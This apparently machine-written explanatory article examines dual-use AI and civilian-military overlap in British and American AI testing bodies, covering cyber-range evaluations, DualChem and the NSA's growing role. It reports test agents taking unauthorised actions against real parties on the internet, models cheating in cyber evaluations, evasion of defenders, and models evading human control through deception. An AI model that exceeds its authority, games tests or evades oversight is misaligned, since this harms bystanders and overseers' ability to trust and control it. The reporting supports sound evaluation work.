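# Dual-use AI and quantum technologies, and the overlap of civilian and military roles in government AI safety work

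## Dual-use technology and the government bodies that test AI

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Nuclear equipment, lasers and navigation instruments have long been dual-use, and today's most capable AI models and many quantum devices are too. Since 2023, Britain and the United States have run civilian institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities. These institutes work with defence and intelligence agencies that have their own uses for the same models.

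Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, shows how close the two kinds of use can be. It is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first. Epic Systems, which makes the patient-records software MyChart, tried Mythos on its own product. It found that certain configurations would let someone view patient records without leaving a trace in the audit trail, according to PYMNTS's *Epic's AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*, which drew on an interview in The New York Times.

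The US National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Mythos to break into networks, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* (June 2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA at the same time*, citing the Financial Times, added that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model, and that one person close to the arrangement thought it would help infiltrate networks in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether anyone had used the model in a live operation, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the story. These reports rely on anonymous sources, unlike the account of hospital use, which came from a named executive at Epic.

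Military and intelligence bodies also do defensive work. A US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a red-team test, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that British government hackathons using frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the moment) found more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which staff then patched. The term "dual-use" causes so much confusion partly because a military or intelligence use can be defensive, such as a spy agency fixing its own network, and a civilian can use the same kind of model to rob a hospital.

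### Two meanings of one word

In export law, "dual-use" refers to civilian and military use. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 applies the term to items, including software and technology, "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force* noted in September 2021 that the definition also covers anything that could help someone design, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

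According to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the EU's official summary of the regulation, exporters need an authorisation to send items listed in an annex out of the Union. The annex groups these items under ten headings, from nuclear materials to computers and aerospace propulsion, and sets technical thresholds for many of them. An unlisted item can still need an authorisation if the buyer intends it for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Officials therefore look at the end-user and the purpose as well as the goods.

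Biologists use "dual-use" for research that can serve good or harmful ends, whoever pursues them. RAND, an American research organisation, connects this sense to the Fink Report, which a US National Research Council committee led by the biologist Gerald Fink published in 2004. In a well-known Australian case from 2001, researchers trying to make mice infertile added an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus and produced a strain that killed even some vaccinated mice. No army was involved in the work, but people worried that somebody might try the same thing with smallpox.

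The two senses of "dual-use", civilian or military and beneficial or harmful, often classify the same use differently. Ransomware that locks a hospital's computers does harm without any military purpose, and an army surgeon who uses AI to read a scan is a military user doing good. Even the EU regulation goes beyond the civilian and military distinction in places. It requires authorisation for exports of cybersurveillance equipment that buyers are likely to use for internal repression, a concern that applies to police at least as much as to soldiers.

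President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, combined the two senses in the term "dual-use foundation model". AGORA's copy of the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines this as a model trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and is applicable in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

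Three examples followed:

- a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- a model that enables powerful offensive cyber operations by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically;
- a model that can evade human control through deception.

None of these examples requires a military user. The weapons example is about amateurs, since armies already have experts, and it fits the biologists' sense of dual use, in which the same work can do good or harm. The hacking example fits both senses, because intelligence agencies and criminals want the same ability. Deception by the model fits neither very well, because the danger is that no human is choosing the use. The definition depended on a model's underlying abilities, so it still applied if the developer added safeguards, the training and filters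 that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests.

### Why an AI model is harder to sort than a centrifuge

A gas centrifuge is a clear example of dual-use technology. It spins uranium to concentrate the isotope that fissions, and the same machine can supply a power station or a bomb programme. But it is a physical object in a building, with measurable specifications, and inspectors can sample the uranium it produces. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%, while weapons normally need about 90%.

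An inspector has much less to measure in an AI model, which has no equivalent of an enrichment level. The model consists of weights, the parameter values that training produces, and anyone who holds them can copy them like any other file. The request that leads Mythos to a vulnerability in MyChart could also lead it to one in a foreign ministry's server. The two cases differ in whether the system's owner agreed to the search and what the finder does with the result, and an inspector can't see either in the weights.

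Anthropic describes Mythos as a "general-purpose" model and attributes its success with vulnerabilities to its coding ability, in a statement that appears in TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*. There is therefore no separate hacking component that a regulator could license on its own. Buyers and staff also overlap. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, reportedly had Anthropic's engineers in its offices even though the department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, after a dispute over restrictions on military use.

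Customers also choose how to use a technology after they buy it. Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about threats, pointed to Cobalt Strike as a warning. The tool simulates intrusions and was intended for security teams to practise defending against them. Attackers have abused it since its launch in 2012, including against hospitals, and TechTarget reported that Health-ISAC, Microsoft and the tool's owner made no real progress against the abuse until 2023.

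A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can choose its customers, monitor their requests and cut them off, which a centrifuge maker cannot do after delivery. Project Glasswing worked this way, with about 40 organisations at first and roughly 150 more from June, while others had to wait. Sha Edathumparampil, the digital chief of Baptist Health South Florida, complained in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos* that healthcare seemed to be absent from the partner list. Hospitals arguably needed the head start more than the technology companies did, because they cannot easily take clinical systems offline and so are slow to patch them.

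Choosing customers also works only while rivals lack the same ability. Semafor estimated that the best open-source models, which anyone can download and run, were less than a year behind the frontier. By October 2026, Google had announced that its own model, Gemini 4 Argon, had found a critical flaw in hospital software used worldwide (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). Controlling who can buy a model seems to allow more time for repairs, but it does little about models that are already publicly available.

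Quantum technologies are closer to the centrifuge, since most are specialised hardware. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, physical systems such as single atoms or superconducting circuits that can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. It can solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary computer by making these combinations interfere. These problems include simulating molecules and, with a large enough machine, the factoring problem that protects RSA encryption. Quantum sensors use atoms because slight changes in gravity or a magnetic field measurably alter their state, which makes them useful for brain scanning, surveying and navigation without satellites. Quantum networking sends quantum states between separate devices, usually as particles of light, to link quantum computers or to share encryption keys in a way that exposes an eavesdropper.

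### The American and British bodies

The US government's testing of frontier models developed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian Commerce Department agency that works on measurement methods and technical standards. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI is responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses adversaries' models and develops evaluation methods with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Its duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

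The NSA, a Defense Department agency, gathers signals intelligence (intercepted communications and data) and protects national security systems, the government networks that carry classified or military information. Under Executive Order 14409, its director also designates certain AI models as "covered frontier models" because of their advanced cyber capabilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, defend their networks.

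Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in central government that tests leading models before and after release. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until the summer of 2026, when the government broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, answers to the Foreign Secretary. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises the public and private sectors on cyber defence. A British hospital that reports an intrusion to the NCSC is therefore dealing with part of an agency that carries out intrusions abroad, whereas an American hospital can go to CISA, which is not an intelligence service. AISI also partners with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation.

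Both testing institutes have changed their names. According to the AI Security Institute, AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce and then became the AI Safety Institute. When it took its current name in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that its work would not change. But the same press release, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new criminal misuse team and a partnership with Dstl, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* treated the renaming as a real change of direction, which seems the better reading.

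The American institute also dates from 2023, according to *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), from EA Crux Project's partly machine-written wiki. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI, saying in a US Department of Commerce statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". It stayed within NIST, as NIST (2025) told staff.

The newest name comes from a September 2026 order in which Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Hindustan Times printed the order in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The order kept the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term refers to the same technology. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that agencies had applied the order unevenly.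 CAISI's own page has the new name at the top and, further down, a "CAISI" assessment of a Chinese model.

| Date | Body | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain | AI Safety Institute starts work | GovInsider |
| 2023 | United States | AI Safety Institute begins within NIST | EA Crux Project |
| February 2025 | Britain | New name: AI Security Institute | DSIT |
| June 2025 | United States | New name: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | NIST |
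| July 2026 | Britain | Government announces move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office |
| Autumn 2026 | United States | New style: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST |

### Four tests of how civilian a body is

An organisation's parent department is a poor guide to how civilian it is in practice. A better guide is the combination of its legal mandate, who funds and staffs it, whether it publishes its findings, and who can hold it to account.

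AISI has a civilian purpose, which is to inform governments so that they can keep the public safe, but it has little power to pursue it. Its access to models before release depends on voluntary agreements with developers, as described in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements too. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 sets out GCHQ's functions, which include monitoring communications and interfering with equipment. GCHQ therefore has a firmer legal footing than AISI, which could matter if the two ever disagree.

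The AI Security Institute's funding suggests that it is a civilian body, but its staffing is more mixed. It reported £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, many of them from companies and universities. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, gives its American counterpart's budget as $10 million a year, but EA Crux Project lists the same figure as the initial budget, so it may be out of date. A small budget matters because a testing body that cannot afford its own experts or computers has to borrow them, and defence and intelligence agencies have plenty of both.

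GCHQ's former chief AI officer, Adam Beaumont, became AISI's interim director in 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that the appointment would strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence agencies. In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and government adviser, replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Beaumont's return means that someone who knows AISI's work closely now works for an agency that exploits vulnerabilities, but his career does not prove that GCHQ steered the institute's research.

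Whether a body publishes its work is the easiest test to check, but also the easiest to read too much into. AISI publishes technical reports and gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, and CAISI has published assessments of foreign models. But the NCSC, which is part of an intelligence agency, also publishes a great deal of security advice. What a body leaves out is more telling. For example, Narayan's October announcement that British testing was under way did not name all the models involved.

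Accountability depends on whether outsiders can question a body in public and get an answer. Within two months of the announcement that AISI would move, Parliament's Science and Technology Committee had received a letter from three ministers about the wider reorganisation and taken evidence from six witnesses. It published all of this material (UK Parliament, *Machinery of government changes*, 2026). GCHQ answers to the Intelligence and Security Committee, which hears most of its evidence in private. Similarly, the US Congress's science and commerce committees can question NIST in open hearings, while its intelligence committees mostly question the NSA in private.

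## Why a test of dangerous AI abilities has military value

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. The British and American institutes run theirs mainly in hacking, biology and chemistry, and AISI studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These tests are meant to warn governments and developers of danger early. But the best way to learn whether a model can break into a company's network is to have it try on a realistic replica, which leaves the testers with tools and knowledge that an attacker would also want.

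### The steps of an evaluation and what each one produces

Testers first choose a threat. According to its *Our Research Agenda*, AISI works out hacking scenarios with the NCSC and other government cyber experts, then defines the abilities a model would need for each. A guide from a Washington think tank, CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, recommends asking who the attacker is, what that person can already do, and which bottleneck the model removes. A hospital's security staff could use the resulting scenario to decide what to protect first, and a regulator could use it to decide what level of ability should trigger a rule. An offensive unit could use the same bottlenecks to decide which tasks to automate.

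Specialists then write the tasks. AISI has 96 short hacking tasks, from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need more than ten years' experience (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). It once relied on public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver exploits a weakness to reach a hidden piece of data. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, so the institute began building cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks. Security staff can practise on a range, a regulator can run each new model through it and compare the results, and a military unit can rehearse on it. The unit could also train its own model there, because automatic scoring can supply the rewards that training needs. SpecterOps, the American security company that helped AISI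 build its ranges, sells ready-made and custom ones to other customers (SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*).

The testers also need a model that will attempt the tasks. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which use tricks to get around safeguards, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. With safeguards on, a low score on an ability test could mean that the model lacked the skill or that it refused. Developers therefore give testers versions with reduced safeguards. A regulator can use these versions to learn what could happen if somebody removed the safeguards or stole the model, and a defender could use them to search its own systems for weaknesses without constant refusals. Access to these versions is valuable to an offensive unit even without test results.

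The model's performance depends heavily on the tools and computing budget that testers give it. They connect it to agent software, which lets it run commands, use hacking tools and keep track of a long job. They set the computing budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average.

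Pushing a model this way gives a regulator a more accurate estimate of the most the model can do. A defender can point the same agent software at its own network. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI's staff did this with their research platform. The software becomes an attack tool when someone points it at another organisation's network. It is probably the easiest product of an evaluation to transfer to an offensive unit, because it needs little change beyond a new target.

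One way to score a model is by its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert would need) that it completes at a given success rate. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon for 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the next models exceeded that trend (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Defenders can use such trends to guess how long they have to prepare. Scores can also trigger rules. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

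A military planner can use test scores to compare countries' AI abilities. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it significantly below the best models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). This was useful safety information because Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model, but it was also an intelligence assessment of a Chinese capability. The logs behind the scores are more sensitive because they record successful attacks step by step. Testers still need them, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations and a score alone may therefore be wrong.

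Finally, AISI shares its findings with the rest of the British government, the US government, national security partners and the developers. Much less reaches the public. In April 2026 the minister Liz Kendall cited AISI's results in an open letter urging company boards to discuss cyber risk regularly (Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*). An offensive unit would learn much more from the full findings than from that letter.

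A test can uncover real weaknesses as well as simulated ones. Irregular, a private testing company, was making its evaluations more realistic when its system found three zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about (Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*). Irregular disclosed the flaws, and the makers fixed them. An intelligence agency with the same findings would have had to decide whether to disclose them.

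### AISI's simulated company networks

AISI's cyber ranges show how much a series of such tests can reveal. The Last Ones, the range that made news in April 2026, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected internal database, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and has to find and link together weaknesses that the designers planted.

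Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves the kind of technology that runs industrial machinery. By May, AISI had tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones six times out of ten and Cooling Tower three times. A result can therefore go out of date within weeks, even if no new product is launched.

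Both ranges were easy targets in some ways, because no defenders were watching and models weren't penalised for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but couldn't tell from the test how it would do against good defences.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026) reports that SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security design. The corporate, management and research systems each had separate account controls, administrators had a dedicated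 workstation, and automated software monitored individual machines for malicious activity. Nobody deliberately built in an attack path. The testers told the model to take control of the research division's Windows systems and gave it no further guidance.

| Results published | Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
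| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI estimated that a full-length run on the older ranges cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, neither of which could finish The Last Ones.

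Several of AISI's caveats make the result less alarming. The safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and the machines lacked the latest patches and one of Windows' built-in protections. The range also had no cloud services, which is rare in a real company's network. A mistake in the router settings let the models reach protected internal systems sooner than AISI intended, but the mistake was part of the range, so it presumably helped GPT-5.6 Sol too, and Sol still failed every time. Comparing the OpenAI models on this one range gives better evidence of a jump in ability than comparing April's results with December's, because both the models and the networks were different.

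Other caveats suggest that the models can do more than AISI measured. Better agent software, a larger budget or human guidance could each have improved the results, and AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker.

For an intelligence agency, the biggest gap is stealth. A spy normally wants to stay in a network unnoticed for months, and Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that Zero Energy gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular had run a closer test of this in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on its evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). So the new models seem to have improved much more at breaking in than at hiding. That improvement is more useful to a criminal who wants to lock up a hospital's files,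 or to an army that wants to disable a network at the start of a war, than to a spy.

Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. He expected freely downloadable models to reach Astra's level of hacking ability during 2027, citing AISI's estimate that they trail the best models by four to six months. He advised organisations to patch flaws within hours and to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. A military planner could instead conclude from the same figures that, at $168 an attempt, it is cheap to try to break into hundreds of networks and exploit the ones where the attack succeeds.

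### DualChem and the chemistry problem

Testers can safely have a model attack a fake network, but they have no equally safe way to have it make a chemical weapon, so chemistry tests consist mostly of questions. DualChem, which the American company Scale AI released in October 2026, has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising compounds. It is the first benchmark, or standardised test, to come out of a research agreement that Scale signed with CAISI in February 2025. The "dual" in its name means beneficial and harmful, since knowing how to synthesise a protein, for instance, can help someone make either kind of material.

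Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models' judgement of risk surprised the researchers more. The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was, and they usually answered questions even after marking them as potentially dual-use. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

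This is helpful to developers and regulators because it shows that a model can recognise a risky question without acting on that recognition. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, wanted to know how much a novice could gain from a model, but a score on written questions doesn't measure that directly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested people instead, using computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI models did better than novices with only the internet, and on some tasks better than experts. This still doesn't show that an amateur could make a weapon in a laboratory.

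A state weapons programme already employs chemists, so it would learn little from a model that gets two-thirds of the answers right, but it might be more interested in the questions. Government specialists advised on the scope and types of question (Sehwag, *Introducing DualChem*, 2026), and experts rated how dangerous the questions were. Together, the questions and ratings are a guide to what those experts worry about. A military unit that protects troops from chemical attack could use the guide to plan its detectors and training, and a hostile programme could use it to look for gaps. Scale keeps the data private mainly so that developers can't train their models on the answers, which also keeps the guide out of circulation.

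The pressure to write riskier questions will probably grow. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, by RAND researchers Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), used item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability. It found that evaluators no longer learn anything new from many of the tasks, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. To keep their tests informative, evaluators have to use more of those difficult tasks, which are also the ones a weapon-maker would find most useful. AISI made a similar change when it moved from public puzzles to a hardened network.

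### When protection looks like weapons work

The US government recognised this problem in October 2024, when President Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI. It told the Energy and Homeland Security departments and the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to plan classified evaluations of whether models could help create chemical and biological threats. The plan had to consider safeguards so that nobody would mistake the evaluations for the development of offensive capability.

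Such safeguards are hard to design because of how the Biological Weapons Convention works. The treaty, which took effect in 1975, bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", along with equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. The ban depends on purpose, not on a list of forbidden germs, so a laboratory may grow a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine but not to arm a missile. The treaty has no inspectors to check which it is doing. The Chemical Weapons Convention also depends on purpose, but it requires countries to declare certain chemicals and facilities and has an international body that inspects them.

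The United States has already had a similar argument over biology. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed a Pentagon project called Bacchus, in which a team built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. The team produced a harmless relative of anthrax. The newspaper also described a CIA project that had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. US officials called the work defensive. Critics replied that Washington would have been alarmed to find another country doing such work in secret.

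Bacchus closely resembled a modern capability evaluation, except that it used people and equipment instead of a model. Asking a model questions is easier to defend under the treaty because it produces no germs and no bomb. Checking in a laboratory whether the model's answers work is harder to defend. Classification adds to the problem because other governments cannot see the test plan or the list of people who receive the results, which are the best evidence of a peaceful purpose. AISI's research agenda also omits the details of its work in this field. Publishing them could help someone make a weapon, so each government has to ask the others for trust while giving them little evidence.

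Hacking tests have no equivalent treaty, but outsiders can look for signs of a test's purpose. A defensive test would normally use a generic network, measure whether defenders notice the attack, and pass the results to people who can fix the problems. An offensive rehearsal would copy a particular foreign network and reward the model for staying hidden. Zero Energy looks defensive by these standards, although it did not test human defenders. But a contractor could turn a generic test network into a copy of a real target without rebuilding it, so these signs only show how someone is using the network now.

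A test can also become an attack by accident. On 28 July 2026 AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet (Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). Those affected would have had trouble telling a failed safety test from a hostile operation. The testers had deliberately provided internet access and turned off the filters meant to block dangerous hacking, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). For Zero Energy, AISI kept the internet off.

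### Can evaluation be purely defensive?

Those who call this work defensive argue, with good reason, that no one can defend against an ability that no one has measured. RAND's experience supports them. Its earlier study, using chatbots from 2025, found that AI gave people no statistically significant help with hacking tasks, and that they almost never solved the hard ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available AI agents on the same challenges a few months later. The agents solved every one in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. A government that relied on the first study would have badly underestimated what an unskilled attacker could do.

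The argument shows that defenders need measurements, but others could benefit from them too, and AISI itself calls AI hacking abilities dual-use. How much defenders learn is also easy to overstate. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh admitted none of his advice in December was new. Companies already knew to patch quickly, use passkeys and keep tested backups, but the test gave them a reason to act faster and gave ministers a reason to make them do so.

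Tests that measure only attacks are also poorly suited to studying defence. Sperisen and colleagues note that such tests leave out whatever AI does for defenders. They recommend tests with active defenders, though these cost more and depend on how good the defenders are. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre similarly warns that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. An institute would have a better claim to be doing defensive work if it measured detection and repair as carefully as it measures break-ins.

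How much an offensive agency gains from a test depends on what it could get elsewhere. The NSA and GCHQ have their own hackers and can deal with AI companies directly, so they probably learn little from a published score. They have more to gain from working agent software, logs of successful attacks, and early access to a model without safeguards. These most need separate handling if a civilian institute is to stay civilian.

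A ban on all contact between institutes and intelligence agencies would make the tests worse. The NCSC knows how real intruders behave and how good networks are built, and its review presumably made Zero Energy a more realistic test. An institute can take that kind of advice without handing over its attack logs in return.

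## How US testing moved from a civilian institute toward the NSA

In late 2024 the NSA joined government tests of AI models as one member of a taskforce chaired by a civilian institute within NIST. By June 2026 the NSA's director could decide which models count as advanced hacking systems, while NIST could only advise on how the test should work. CAISI kept testing models throughout, but authority over the decisions around the tests, above all where to set the threshold and which models cross it, shifted toward the NSA.

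### A civilian chair and military members

President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 divided the testing by subject. It made the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, the main contact for companies that volunteered their models. The institute had already announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The Energy Department was to cover nuclear and radiological risks, and the NSA was to build its own classified tests of how far a model could speed up offensive hacking. The NSA's part in testing commercial models therefore began under Biden.

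A month after the memorandum, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce and took the chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the other founding members:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
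- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

The taskforce's members agreed to lend experts and equipment, develop new tests together and run joint red-team exercises. This suited a small institute with no weapons laboratories or intelligence sources of its own. The taskforce covered biology, chemistry, nuclear security and hacking, but also "conventional military capabilities", which is an odd subject for a civilian standards agency. Military questions were therefore part of the institute's work well before the NSA took a leading role.

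The June 2025 renaming changed the institute's direction more than its place in government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept CAISI as the companies' main contact, and TRAINS grew to more than ten agencies by May 2026. But the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, a job closer to intelligence work.

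### The May 2026 agreements and the "knife fight"

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies could take part.

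CAISI could therefore already host an NSA specialist in a classified room to help test an unreleased model that lacked safeguards. The announcement set no public limits on how visiting evaluators could use the results.

The announcement disappeared from NIST's website within days. Gold reported for CNN in *'It feels like early COVID'* that the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with an order Trump planned to sign. By then, the administration was divided over who should evaluate models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person who called the dispute a "knife fight" between Commerce officials and national security aides.

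The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from the White House, had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop volunteering their models and that other countries would see safety testing as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. A group of pro-industry aides distrusted all regulation. Most of these accounts come from anonymous insiders, who had reasons to make their rivals look bad.

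Congress did not divide neatly by party. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told Defense One (2026) that it would be "insane" to deny the NSA the most capable hacking tools. He also wanted a role for Commerce, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*.

On 21 May, Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an executive order on AI, saying he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a model, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The Next Web reported that it would also have given CAISI a formal mandate. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days and did not mention CAISI.

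### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test and design a voluntary programme around it. The Treasury, the NSA (on behalf of the Defense Department, which the order calls the Department of War) and CISA build the test and determine the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They must consult several others, including NIST's director.

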